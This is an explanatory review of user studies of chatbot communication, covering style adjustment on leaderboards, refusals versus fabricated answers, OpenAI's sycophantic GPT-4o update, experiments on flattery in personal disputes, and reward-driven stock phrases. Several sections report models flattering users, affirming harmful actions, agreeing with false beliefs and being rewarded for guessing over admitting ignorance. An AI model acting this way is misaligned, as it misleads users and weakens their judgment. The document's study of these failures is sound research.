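Models with statistically similar scores share a place, so a small change in score can move a model several places. The top model stayed first under every adjustment. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a similar method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth when Scale AI adjusted for answer length.

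The weights from one kind of request may not suit another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site's operators noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on web search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and they went back to the unadjusted ranking for search while they studied why. They have since used the same method to correct for other influences on votes, including a preference for the answer on the left.

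### Is style noise or part of quality?

People who want to remove style from the score point out that voters often cannot check an answer, so good presentation can hide bad content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowdworkers, experts and language models deliberately flawed answers, and these judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If leaderboard voters judge the same way, a leaderboard that does not adjust for style rewards companies for padding.

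Others think that style is part of what users need. Ruth, the museum visitor, wanted to know whether there was a lift, and her chatbot surrounded the answer with praise and nine tips. A single sentence would have been more useful to someone reading on a phone at the foot of the stairs. A heading or a list can also help a reader find the right step in long instructions. A score that doesn't count such differences measures only part of a chatbot's usefulness.

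The adjustment can also remove substance by mistake. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it sets out its reasoning step by step. The formula would attribute some of that advantage to length. The group therefore described its analysis as observational and said it wanted to run randomised trials.

By July 2026 Arena had moved some way towards the second view, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". Its main worry was that a stylish answer might hide errors, so it began checking answers for them. Software extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from about 170,000 contests and looked them up on the web. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true. The answer with the more truthful claims wins a second, factual contest, and users can choose a ranking in which these contests count for 25% and people's votes for 75%.

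The votes and the factual contests agreed only weakly, so voters were mostly not picking the more accurate answer. However, a ranking by accuracy alone would also be flawed, because an answer that makes no claims beats a false answer and ties with a true one. As Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains, a chatbot could then avoid every error by making no claims.

An experiment could test whether an answer's length and layout help the reader, which checking facts does not settle. Researchers would write the same facts in a short and a long version, each with and without lists, and randomly give each person one version to use in a task that depends on the answer. They would record how many people completed the task correctly and how long it took, and ask other people to vote between the versions. If 65% voted for the long version but only 70% of its readers succeeded,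 compared with 85% for the short one, voters would be favouring the less useful answer. If the version with lists won more votes and also helped more people succeed, adjusting for lists would penalise the more useful answers. The results could easily differ between length and lists, or between a recipe and a medical question.

Part of the preference for longer answers may come from seeing two answers side by side, as the BlenderBot test suggested, whereas most chatbot users see only one.

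### Longer conversations and formal language

*How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of the conversation rather than of the answer. Its 24 participants, mostly students, asked two chatbots built on GPT-4 questions taken from Reddit. One chatbot answered immediately, and the other first asked three, five or seven follow-up questions, with eight participants for each number. Half of the participants' questions suited a conversation, such as what to do when you feel lost in life, and half were simple, such as what a newsstand is.

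| Follow-up questions asked | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' satisfaction, questions that suit a conversation | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Users' satisfaction, simple questions | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| Observers' rating of helpfulness, questions that suit a conversation | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.08 | 3.89 |
| Observers' rating of freedom from repetition, same questions | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.68 | 3.57 |

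All scores run from 1 to 5. Seven follow-up questions raised users' satisfaction by 0.69 points, to 4.33, when the subject suited a conversation, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). But the 4.33 comes from only 12 conversations, and Huang and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few would usually reach that level of significance by chance. The nine crowdworkers who observed each conversation saw no gain in helpfulness and noticed more repetition. The content also changed, because after asking seven questions a chatbot has more information about the user and can give a different answer.

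*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (Cox, 2024) compares chatbots that asked people for information in formal or casual language. In the first study, 187 people said how willing they would be to give the chatbot their income, credit score or medical history for life insurance. When it asked for medical history, people found the formal version more competent and more appropriate. In the second study, 156 people discussed flossing with the chatbot. Among those who did not floss every day, people who talked to the formal version gave more specific answers that were easier to act on.

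The two flossing scripts were similar in formality. On a scale from 0 to 100, based on the kinds of words in a text, the casual one scored 40.5 and the formal one 47.5. The experiment is unusual in measuring what people did in response as well as what they liked. However, its chatbot asked the questions, and people may want something different from one that answers them.

In Cox's third study, 169 people talked to a chatbot over three weeks. Some versions referred back to what a person had said the week before, either quoting or paraphrasing it. People found both kinds more intelligent and engaging than a version that did neither, but the quotations raised worries about privacy.

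### Correct answers, fabricated answers and refusals

In the 2025 survey by Awan and colleagues, refusals and content filters were the second most common frustration, behind invented facts. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people liked refusals or invented facts less when they encountered both in one session.

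The researchers took 36 general questions, on subjects such as health, law and geography, from a public test set called TruthfulQA. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct and a fabricated answer to each, and checked that the fabricated ones were false. They then recruited 599 adults in the United States through Prolific and showed each person 18 questions, each with one answer. The answers appeared letter by letter, as if a chatbot were typing them.

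| What participants saw | Correct | Fabricated | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that never refused | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A chatbot that refused rarely | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| A chatbot that refused often | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The researchers split each of the two refusing versions in half, which made five groups of about 120 people. Half the people in each refusing version saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly identical words. The other half also saw a reason, either that the chatbot had not found enough information or that the information conflicted.

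Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with fabricated ones, and least with refusals. Satisfaction averaged 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals, and correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than fabricated ones, which implies averages of roughly 3.8 and 3.0. No type of refusal scored above 1.91. Participants were not entirely fooled by the fabricated answers, which they rated about 0.8 points out of 5 less accurate than the correct ones.

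Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare.

| Satisfaction with refusals | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 answers | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 answers | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The first rise, of 0.68 points, was highly statistically significant, while the second could be due to chance. Even when the chatbot gave reasons for them, two refusals in 18 answers lowered average satisfaction across the whole session from 3.38 to 3.21, which was only just significant.

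At the end, participants rated the chatbot as a whole on 13 points, including whether it was likeable, trustworthy and useful. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly. A study that collected only these overall ratings would have missed how much people disliked the refusals. Refusing some questions also did not make people think the chatbot's other answers were more accurate than those of the chatbot that never refused.

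Nahar and colleagues found that people's reactions to refusals varied with how strongly they preferred definite answers to uncertainty. Those with a strong preference rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling fabricated answers from correct ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than fabricated ones, compared with 0.93 points among people who tolerated uncertainty well.

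The ratings are a problem for any company that trains a chatbot to please its users. When a chatbot is unsure of an answer, a guess with probability p of being right earns about 3.0 + 0.75p points of satisfaction, while a rare refusal with a reason earns 1.91. The guess scores higher even if p is zero, so a chatbot trained only on ratings like these would never admit that it did not know. If half its guesses were right, refusing would be better only if each wrong answer later lowered the user's satisfaction by at least about 2.9 points, nearly all of the 3.0 it had earned.

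Participants in the experiment did not need the answers, and nothing happened to those who believed a false one, so they had little reason to value a refusal. Someone who had taken the wrong dose of a medicine because of a fabricated answer would probably rate it lower. The questions also all had known answers, which may have made a refusal look like incompetence. Participants could not rephrase a question or ask for a partial answer. About half of the answers they received were false, a much higher share than they would usually get from GPT-5 or Gemini.

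### Explanations, apologies and lecturing

Earlier studies that Nahar and colleagues review consistently found that people dislike a refusal less when it explains the reason or redirects them, though they still preferred a chatbot that did what they asked. One of those studies found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds. The penalty could come from the missing answer or from the implied criticism of the user. Researchers could separate the two by showing people the same refusal with and without a sentence about ethics.

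*Communication Design for an Educational AI Chatbot* (Salminen, Jung and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how often a chatbot apologises or tells people what ought to happen. In this seven-week field study, 44 students at a Finnish university used Cipherbot, a GPT-4 chatbot that answered from their course materials. All of them used the same version, so the study cannot show the effect of a different communication style.

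One researcher labelled 300 of Cipherbot's 8,077 replies. Of these, 99% stated facts, 36% contained an opinion and 7% contained an apology. Nearly all the opinions were about what companies or people should do, such as that platforms should design fair rating systems. A second person labelled 30 of the replies, and the two labellers' agreement was moderate (0.41).

The students did not seem to mind being told what companies should do. Of 208 comments from weekly surveys, 55 (26%) described a problem with communication. The most common problem, in 22 comments, was that Cipherbot could not find an answer, and four comments were about repetition. Salminen and colleagues identified 15 types of problem, and none was lecturing or excessive apology. In a business course, a sentence about what companies should do may be part of the lesson, but the same tone could well irritate someone asking about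 their own life.

Cipherbot's apologies came with errors and failures to answer, so a student who disliked the reply may have minded only the failure. The finding that undergraduates used ChatGPT more in the week after it had apologised more often has the same problem. An experiment could separate the two effects by adding "I'm sorry" to a random half of a chatbot's refusals and leaving everything else the same.

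### How to ask about style

It is better to ask users about length, tone and format separately, because a reply can be too long but well laid out, or short but patronising. The answer options should also let users say what kind of problem they see. For length, they could run from "much too short" to "much too long", with "about right" in the middle. Researchers should report the share of users who chose each answer, because if half find the replies too short and half find them too long, the average can be "about right" even though nobody chose that answer.

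Separate questions are also necessary because, as *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found, telling a model to change one feature of its style can change others too. A company that tells its chatbot to be brief may find that users like the length but trust the answers less. If the company asked only for an overall rating, the two effects could cancel out and the change would seem to have done nothing.

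Researchers also need to record what each person was trying to do, how much they already knew and whether they were in a hurry. One of Huang and colleagues' participants wrote, "Time matters." Another preferred the chatbot that answered at once when they needed something quickly, and the one that asked questions when their situation was complicated.

Suppose 80 of 100 people asking for a quick fact prefer short answers, but only 30 of 100 people planning a trip do. Overall, 55% prefer short answers. A company that shortened every answer based on that figure alone would suit 110 of the 200 people. If it recorded the task and gave the planners longer answers, it would suit 150.

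## Flattery and stock phrases, 2025 to 2026

A single conversation rarely reveals flattery or stock phrases, because praise may be deserved and a phrase becomes a stock phrase only through repetition. In early 2025, OpenAI nevertheless expected to notice if an update made ChatGPT's communication style worse. Before each release, it ran automated tests, had experts chat with the new version, and gave it to a small number of users to see whether they liked it.

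### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and its main model was GPT-4o. OpenAI trains such models partly with reward signals, which are scores based on criteria such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update to ChatGPT. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable replies. It also changed the model's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

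The new version generally did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

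The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger user test would not have helped. Suppose 100,000 people rate each version, and the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 80% to 82% because the new version agrees with people more. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points, so the company can be almost certain that users prefer the new version, but it still doesn't know whether the praise was deserved. The expert testers probably noticed more because they knew how earlier versions had answered similar requests.

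In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if it does well in user tests.

### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people and then tested how flattery affects those who receive it. One comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors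 should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers' best-known figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, appears to be an average gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On ordinary requests for advice, people approved of the action 39% of the time and models about 87%. The approval rates exclude replies that took no side. For 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature, the models' approval rate was 47%. But a typical model took a side on only 1,432 of them, so it approved of roughly one in ten overall.

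Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the differences between those who received approval and those who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

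| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Warm wording did not change how people judged the dispute. People trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as AI, but it influenced them just as much.

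Despite these effects, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings will therefore tend to make it more flattering, as OpenAI did.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The measured effect is the gap between approval and disapproval, so some of it may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise. In the live chat, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been in the right.

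### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This fits the idea that disapproval caused part of the effect in the earlier experiments, but the two teams asked different questions.

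In the longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. People with the flattering chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions.

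People in the flattered group were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The flattered group spent no less time with other people and did not become more likely to think they were better than average. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on the result.

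In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels and in random order. The flattering chatbot was the one 54.6% most wanted to continue with. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### How Reddit users spot flattery

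In the 2025 survey by Awan and colleagues, only five of 170 people named flattery as their main frustration, perhaps because flattery works best on people who don't notice it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied people who did notice it in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, dated July to December 2025, and read a selection closely.

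Some users recognised flattery by the superlatives that opened ChatGPT's replies. Others tested for it. One deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Users also gave the same request to Claude or Gemini, or asked a question again with a different slant to see whether the answer changed.

To counter flattery, people told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they hoped for. Some skipped the compliments, and others moved to another chatbot. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), one user had ChatGPT review a book through a partner's account, which held no memory of the project. Another gave relatives several chatbots and watched them paste one chatbot's answers into the next. The researchers did not test whether any of these remedies worked.

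This second paper uses the same posts as the first, so it cannot confirm the first paper's findings. It also includes many stories about a friend, partner or cousin, without that person's own account. In one, a friend came to believe, after months of using ChatGPT, that someone in their group was a prophet. Such cases deserve attention, but nobody can tell from a forum post what ChatGPT wrote or whether the illness would have developed without it.

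Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about flattery or similar behaviour and 9.46% negative ones. These figures do not show that users are evenly divided. The researchers used 73 search terms to find posts, including "conversation", "letter" and "political", so many of the posts are probably unrelated to flattery. They identified feelings with a list of emotional words, so a complaint that ChatGPT offers nothing but praise and friendliness could easily be counted as approval because "praise" and "friendliness" are pleasant words.

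Some users wrote that they no longer knew which of ChatGPT's answers to believe. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which flattery increased trust, but flattery can take several forms. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study by Sun and Wang that distinguishes a flattering manner from changing an opinion to match the user's. According to Noshin and colleagues, the study found that people trusted a chatbot less when it was very friendly and also agreed too much, because they found it insincere.

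*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a user questionnaire that measures a chatbot's uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. In two studies, people who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (−0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. A single question about flattery would hide these differences.

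### People who want the praise

Some of the Reddit users valued ChatGPT's praise, including people with low self-esteem, people recovering from abusive relationships and people with nobody else to talk to. One, who wrote as a mental health practitioner, argued that GPT-4o acknowledged what people had come through as well as calling them wonderful. The journalist Becca Caddy, who dislikes the praise, interviewed people who enjoy it. The headline of her TechRadar article, *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* (2026), comes from one of them.

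Many of these users were attached to GPT-4o in particular. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested that the new model was cold. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Refines GPT-5 After Backlash, Flags Faster Path to GPT-6*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted mistakes in the launch. He restored paying users' access to GPT-4o, and the company adjusted GPT-5 to sound less robotic. In early 2026, TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* reported that the anger over GPT-4o had never fully subsided.

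OpenAI withdrew one version of ChatGPT for being too agreeable and, within four months, softened another for not being warm enough. The protests show that some people cared a great deal, but not how many. They also took place during the six months that Noshin and colleagues studied, which probably increased the number of posts praising GPT-4o's manner.

Companies may find it hard to train a chatbot that is kind to people and still tells them when they are wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, review an experiment in which three members of Ibrahim and colleagues' team trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They also agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests did not fall,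 so a company that ran only those tests would have missed these problems.

### Comparing what people like with what is correct

To measure flattery, researchers need to know both what users prefer and what is correct. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026, is designed to separate the two. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions on English usage and mathematics or on political and social facts. For 30 of them, they also see an AI's answer and rate it from one to five stars. The researchers randomly vary whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant. Some participants learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and others only afterwards.

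The questions a participant gets wrong are the most informative, because on those the chatbot can't both agree and be correct. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, Chatbot A always answers correctly, and Chatbot B always agrees with the person. The person gives 4.2 stars to answers that match their own and 3.5 to answers that contradict it. Once they know the facts, they give 4.2 stars to correct answers and 1.5 to wrong ones.

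| | Correct answers | Average rating before learning the facts | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, always correct | 100% | 3.99 | 4.20 |
| Chatbot B, always agrees | 70% | 4.20 | 3.39 |

A company that collected only the first rating would choose Chatbot B. Thumbs-up buttons mostly collect this kind of rating, since users rarely learn the facts within seconds of reading a reply.

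Researchers can also test whether a chatbot gives in to pressure by asking a question, objecting to the answer without offering new evidence, and recording whether the answer changes. They should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. A chatbot that always gives in will correct some of its mistakes, and a single total would mix those corrections with the correct answers it abandoned.

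Researchers can test for flattery in personal disputes, which have no answer key, by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side. If it tells both people that they were in the right, it has flattered at least one of them. A Reddit user suggested a similar test to a person whose mother had come to rely on ChatGPT's approval. The person could give ChatGPT the opposite opinion and show her that it approves of that too.

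AI companies now publish some measurements of flattery. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic used automated audits to score Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, at 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower means less flattery. Each score is an average over about 4,000 audits. The scores suggest a small improvement, but they do not come from users or measure how often real conversations contain flattery.

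### Repetition across conversations

A stock phrase is a form of literal repetition across conversations. Suppose a chatbot ends 3% of its replies with "You've got this". Ruth, who asked about the museum, would have had about a 9% chance of seeing it in the three replies she received, and it would have seemed friendly. Someone who reads ten replies a day would see it about nine times in a month. Rules that stop a chatbot from reusing words within a conversation cannot prevent this, because the chatbot starts each conversation afresh.

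OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause of one such habit, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. One researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include the two words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

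The company found the source after GPT-5.4 used the words even more. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy". Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other replies. In training, OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this signal scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same task without them.

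The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy personality. Training on a reward can change how a model writes in other settings, and OpenAI reused some of the model's own replies as training examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

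As with GPT-4o's flattery, rewarding something users might like had a side effect that no routine test measured. OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence because the company could both count words in real conversations and examine the training.

### The prose complaints of 2026

There is also evidence that language models make writing more uniform. Wu and colleagues describe research by Sourati and colleagues on more than 880,000 texts. When models rewrote people's texts, variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%. Ordinary Reddit posts also became more uniform soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but variation in scientific papers had begun to fall earlier, so ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation.

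Other researchers have tracked single words. One group compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-3.5 and identified 21 words that had become suspiciously common, including "delve" and "intricate". Another estimated from changes in vocabulary that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. These results concern older models and scientific prose, so they don't show which phrases chatbots overuse in conversation today.

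The evidence on 2026 models consists mainly of individual complaints. Wu and colleagues collected 28 online discussions and reviews of eight companies' models, up to 1 October 2026.

| Chatbot | Complaint | Favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 5 wrote in a roundabout way and overused certain terms | The same user found Opus 5.5 clearer |
| ChatGPT | In July, long answers that read like documents; in September, GPT-6 Astra's prose was dense and tiring to read | A reviewer praised Astra's prose but still noticed an "AI smell" |
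| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 gave lengthy explanations after a user corrected it; 3.8 Flash sounded moralising when it gave advice | One writer found Gemini 3.8's English practical and readable |

These entries cannot show which chatbot writes best, because most rest on one person's impression, often without the prompt or the reply, and Wu and colleagues did not choose them at random. They do suggest what to test. For example, users complained that ChatGPT's replies were too long and also that they were too dense, so a company that measured only length could record an improvement after shortening its replies, even if they became harder to read.

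The companies have acknowledged some of these complaints. Anthropic said it had responded to criticism of opaque phrasing and jargon in developing Opus 5.5, and that the model now gives its main point earlier. OpenAI cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 to answer more directly, use tighter formatting and correct users when agreeing would not help them. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* adds that quick and longer answers should now have the same tone. These statements describe what the companies intended, and users may or may not have noticed a difference.

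### Counting phrases

To measure a stock phrase, Wu and colleagues propose two rates:

share of replies with the phrase = replies that contain it / all replies

share with an unnecessary use = replies in which it serves no purpose / all replies

A program can compute how often a chatbot uses a phrase, but people have to judge whether those uses are legitimate. OpenAI, for instance, found that most of its model's uses of "frog" were. Patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y" are even harder to judge, because a writer can use them to draw a real distinction or merely to sound emphatic.

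In the invented example below, a company compares two versions of its chatbot. Each reply that contains the phrase contains it once.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies examined | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Replies with the phrase | 400 (2.0%) | 700 (3.5%) |
| Replies with an unnecessary use | 200 (1.0%) | 490 (2.5%) |
| Average length of a reply | 200 words | 400 words |
| Uses per 1,000 words | 0.10 | 0.09 |

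Users of the newer version see the phrase more often only because its replies are twice as long. Shorter replies might solve the problem without changing the model's vocabulary. The share of unnecessary uses has also risen from half to 70%, which the count per 1,000 words would not measure.

Many stock phrases are rare, so researchers need thousands of replies to study them. If a phrase appears in one reply in 1,000, a sample of 100 replies will contain no examples about 90% of the time, while 20,000 replies will contain about 20. The replies should come from many users, since one person writing a fantasy novel could account for most mentions of goblins. Any comparison between chatbot replies and human writing should use texts with the same purpose, since doctors' letters and recipes have different stock phrases.

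Nobody can predict the next stock phrase, so a program should compare all common words and phrases in replies from the old and new versions of a chatbot. If it checks 50,000 phrases at the usual 5% level, about 2,500 will seem to have changed by chance alone, so researchers should make a shortlist from one set of replies and test it on another.

These counts don't show whether a phrase bothers anyone. To find out, a company could give a random half of a group of regular users a version of its chatbot that avoids the phrase, then ask both halves after a day and again after a month how tiresome they find the chatbot's writing. If the phrase annoys people only when it is repeated, the two halves should answer similarly after a day but differently after a month.

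## How to report a user study of a chatbot

Researchers who study computer-written text have long treated people's judgements as the gold standard and used them to check automatic scores. But these judgements are useful as a standard only if a second team can repeat a study and get a similar result. ReproHum, a project organised by Anya Belz and Craig Thomson, tests this by having teams redo earlier studies in which people judged a program's output.

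In two papers from 2023, both cited in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), Belz, Thomson and colleagues described missing information, authors who did not respond and flawed experiments, and wrote of a "reproducibility crisis in human evaluation". Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues note in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) that many papers leave out essential facts about the judges, their instructions and the materials they saw.

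Some repeats do succeed. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study in which people ranked three explanations of a fact check, two of them written by computer models. The new rankings, which covered 40 cases, differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same conclusions. However, Loakman and Lin had instructions from the original authors and could show their judges the same texts as before. A team repeating a chatbot study must instead have new people hold new conversations, perhaps with a model that its developer has since withdrawn.

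### What papers leave out

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer computer-written texts, most commonly dialogue. The researchers checked each paper for 20 details that would help another team repeat the study. They would expect a typical paper to give 15 or 16 of them, but the median paper gave 7.

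| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities people judged | 98% |
| How many texts they judged | 85% |
| How many judges there were | 77% |
| The instructions to the judges | About half |
| What the judges earned | 29% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Among papers with more than one judge, only 51% reported how well the judges agreed. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, even if it was too vague to use, so actual reporting is probably worse.

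Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details of 2,667 judging and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model's answers matched labels that people had settled by discussion about as well as one person's answers match another's. Only 18.7% of the tasks came with a description of how the researchers trained the judges. Researchers gave fewer details when people judged a model's output than when they labelled text for a dataset.

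The two audits counted different things when they checked whether recruitment was reported. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for a recruitment strategy, such as using students or crowdworkers, and found one in 90% of tasks. Mei and colleagues looked for the platform where the researchers had found people, and found it in only 35% of papers. The first team also chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or evaluation, and such papers may describe recruitment more fully. Comparing the two percentages without the definitions would be misleading, and the same is true of findings about chatbots.

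### The main reporting standards

Shimorina and Belz (2021) published *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a form that researchers complete for each experiment. It covers, for example, how they chose the texts, who the judges were, what training the judges had, what they saw on screen and how the researchers processed the answers. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the datasheet's questions and notes that researchers can answer most of them before the study begins. Belz and Thomson published a third version of the datasheet in 2025. Neither audit counted completed datasheets, but the gaps they found suggest that few researchers report everything on the form.

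The Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences published the papers in both audits, has had authors complete a checklist since 2022. It includes questions about instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and ethical approval. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was improving before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. The checklist clearly did not produce a jump in reporting, but this does not prove that it failed, because there was no similar group of papers without one.

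*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the completed checklists of 3,214 papers from a 2025 conference. Authors who answer "no" to a question have to explain why. In the conference's main track, 44.9% of these explanations were blank or at most ten words long. A short explanation can be a good one, so word count is a crude test. Contradictory answers, found in 15.5% of main-track papers, are harder to excuse. For example, some authors answered that they had not used or created any data or software, then that they had documented it.

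In August 2025, the CHART Collaborative, a group of clinicians, researchers, journal editors and patients, published CHART, a reporting standard specifically for chatbots. Their paper, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), describes 137 earlier studies of health advice from chatbots. Fewer than 40% of these gave details such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions or prompts. The group had 531 people rate possible checklist items, and a panel of 48 settled on 12 items with 39 parts. Authors have to report the chatbot's name and version, how they accessed it, the day and place of each question, the exact prompts and all the replies. They also have to define a correct answer and say whether the judges knew which chatbot they were judging.

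Six journals published CHART at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines. Several teams followed it in 2026. In one of their papers, *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, the researchers put 61 questions to five public chatbots over five days. They warned that their results do not establish a stable ranking of the chatbots or show what patients would understand. These teams chose to follow CHART, so their papers don't show how many others ignore it.

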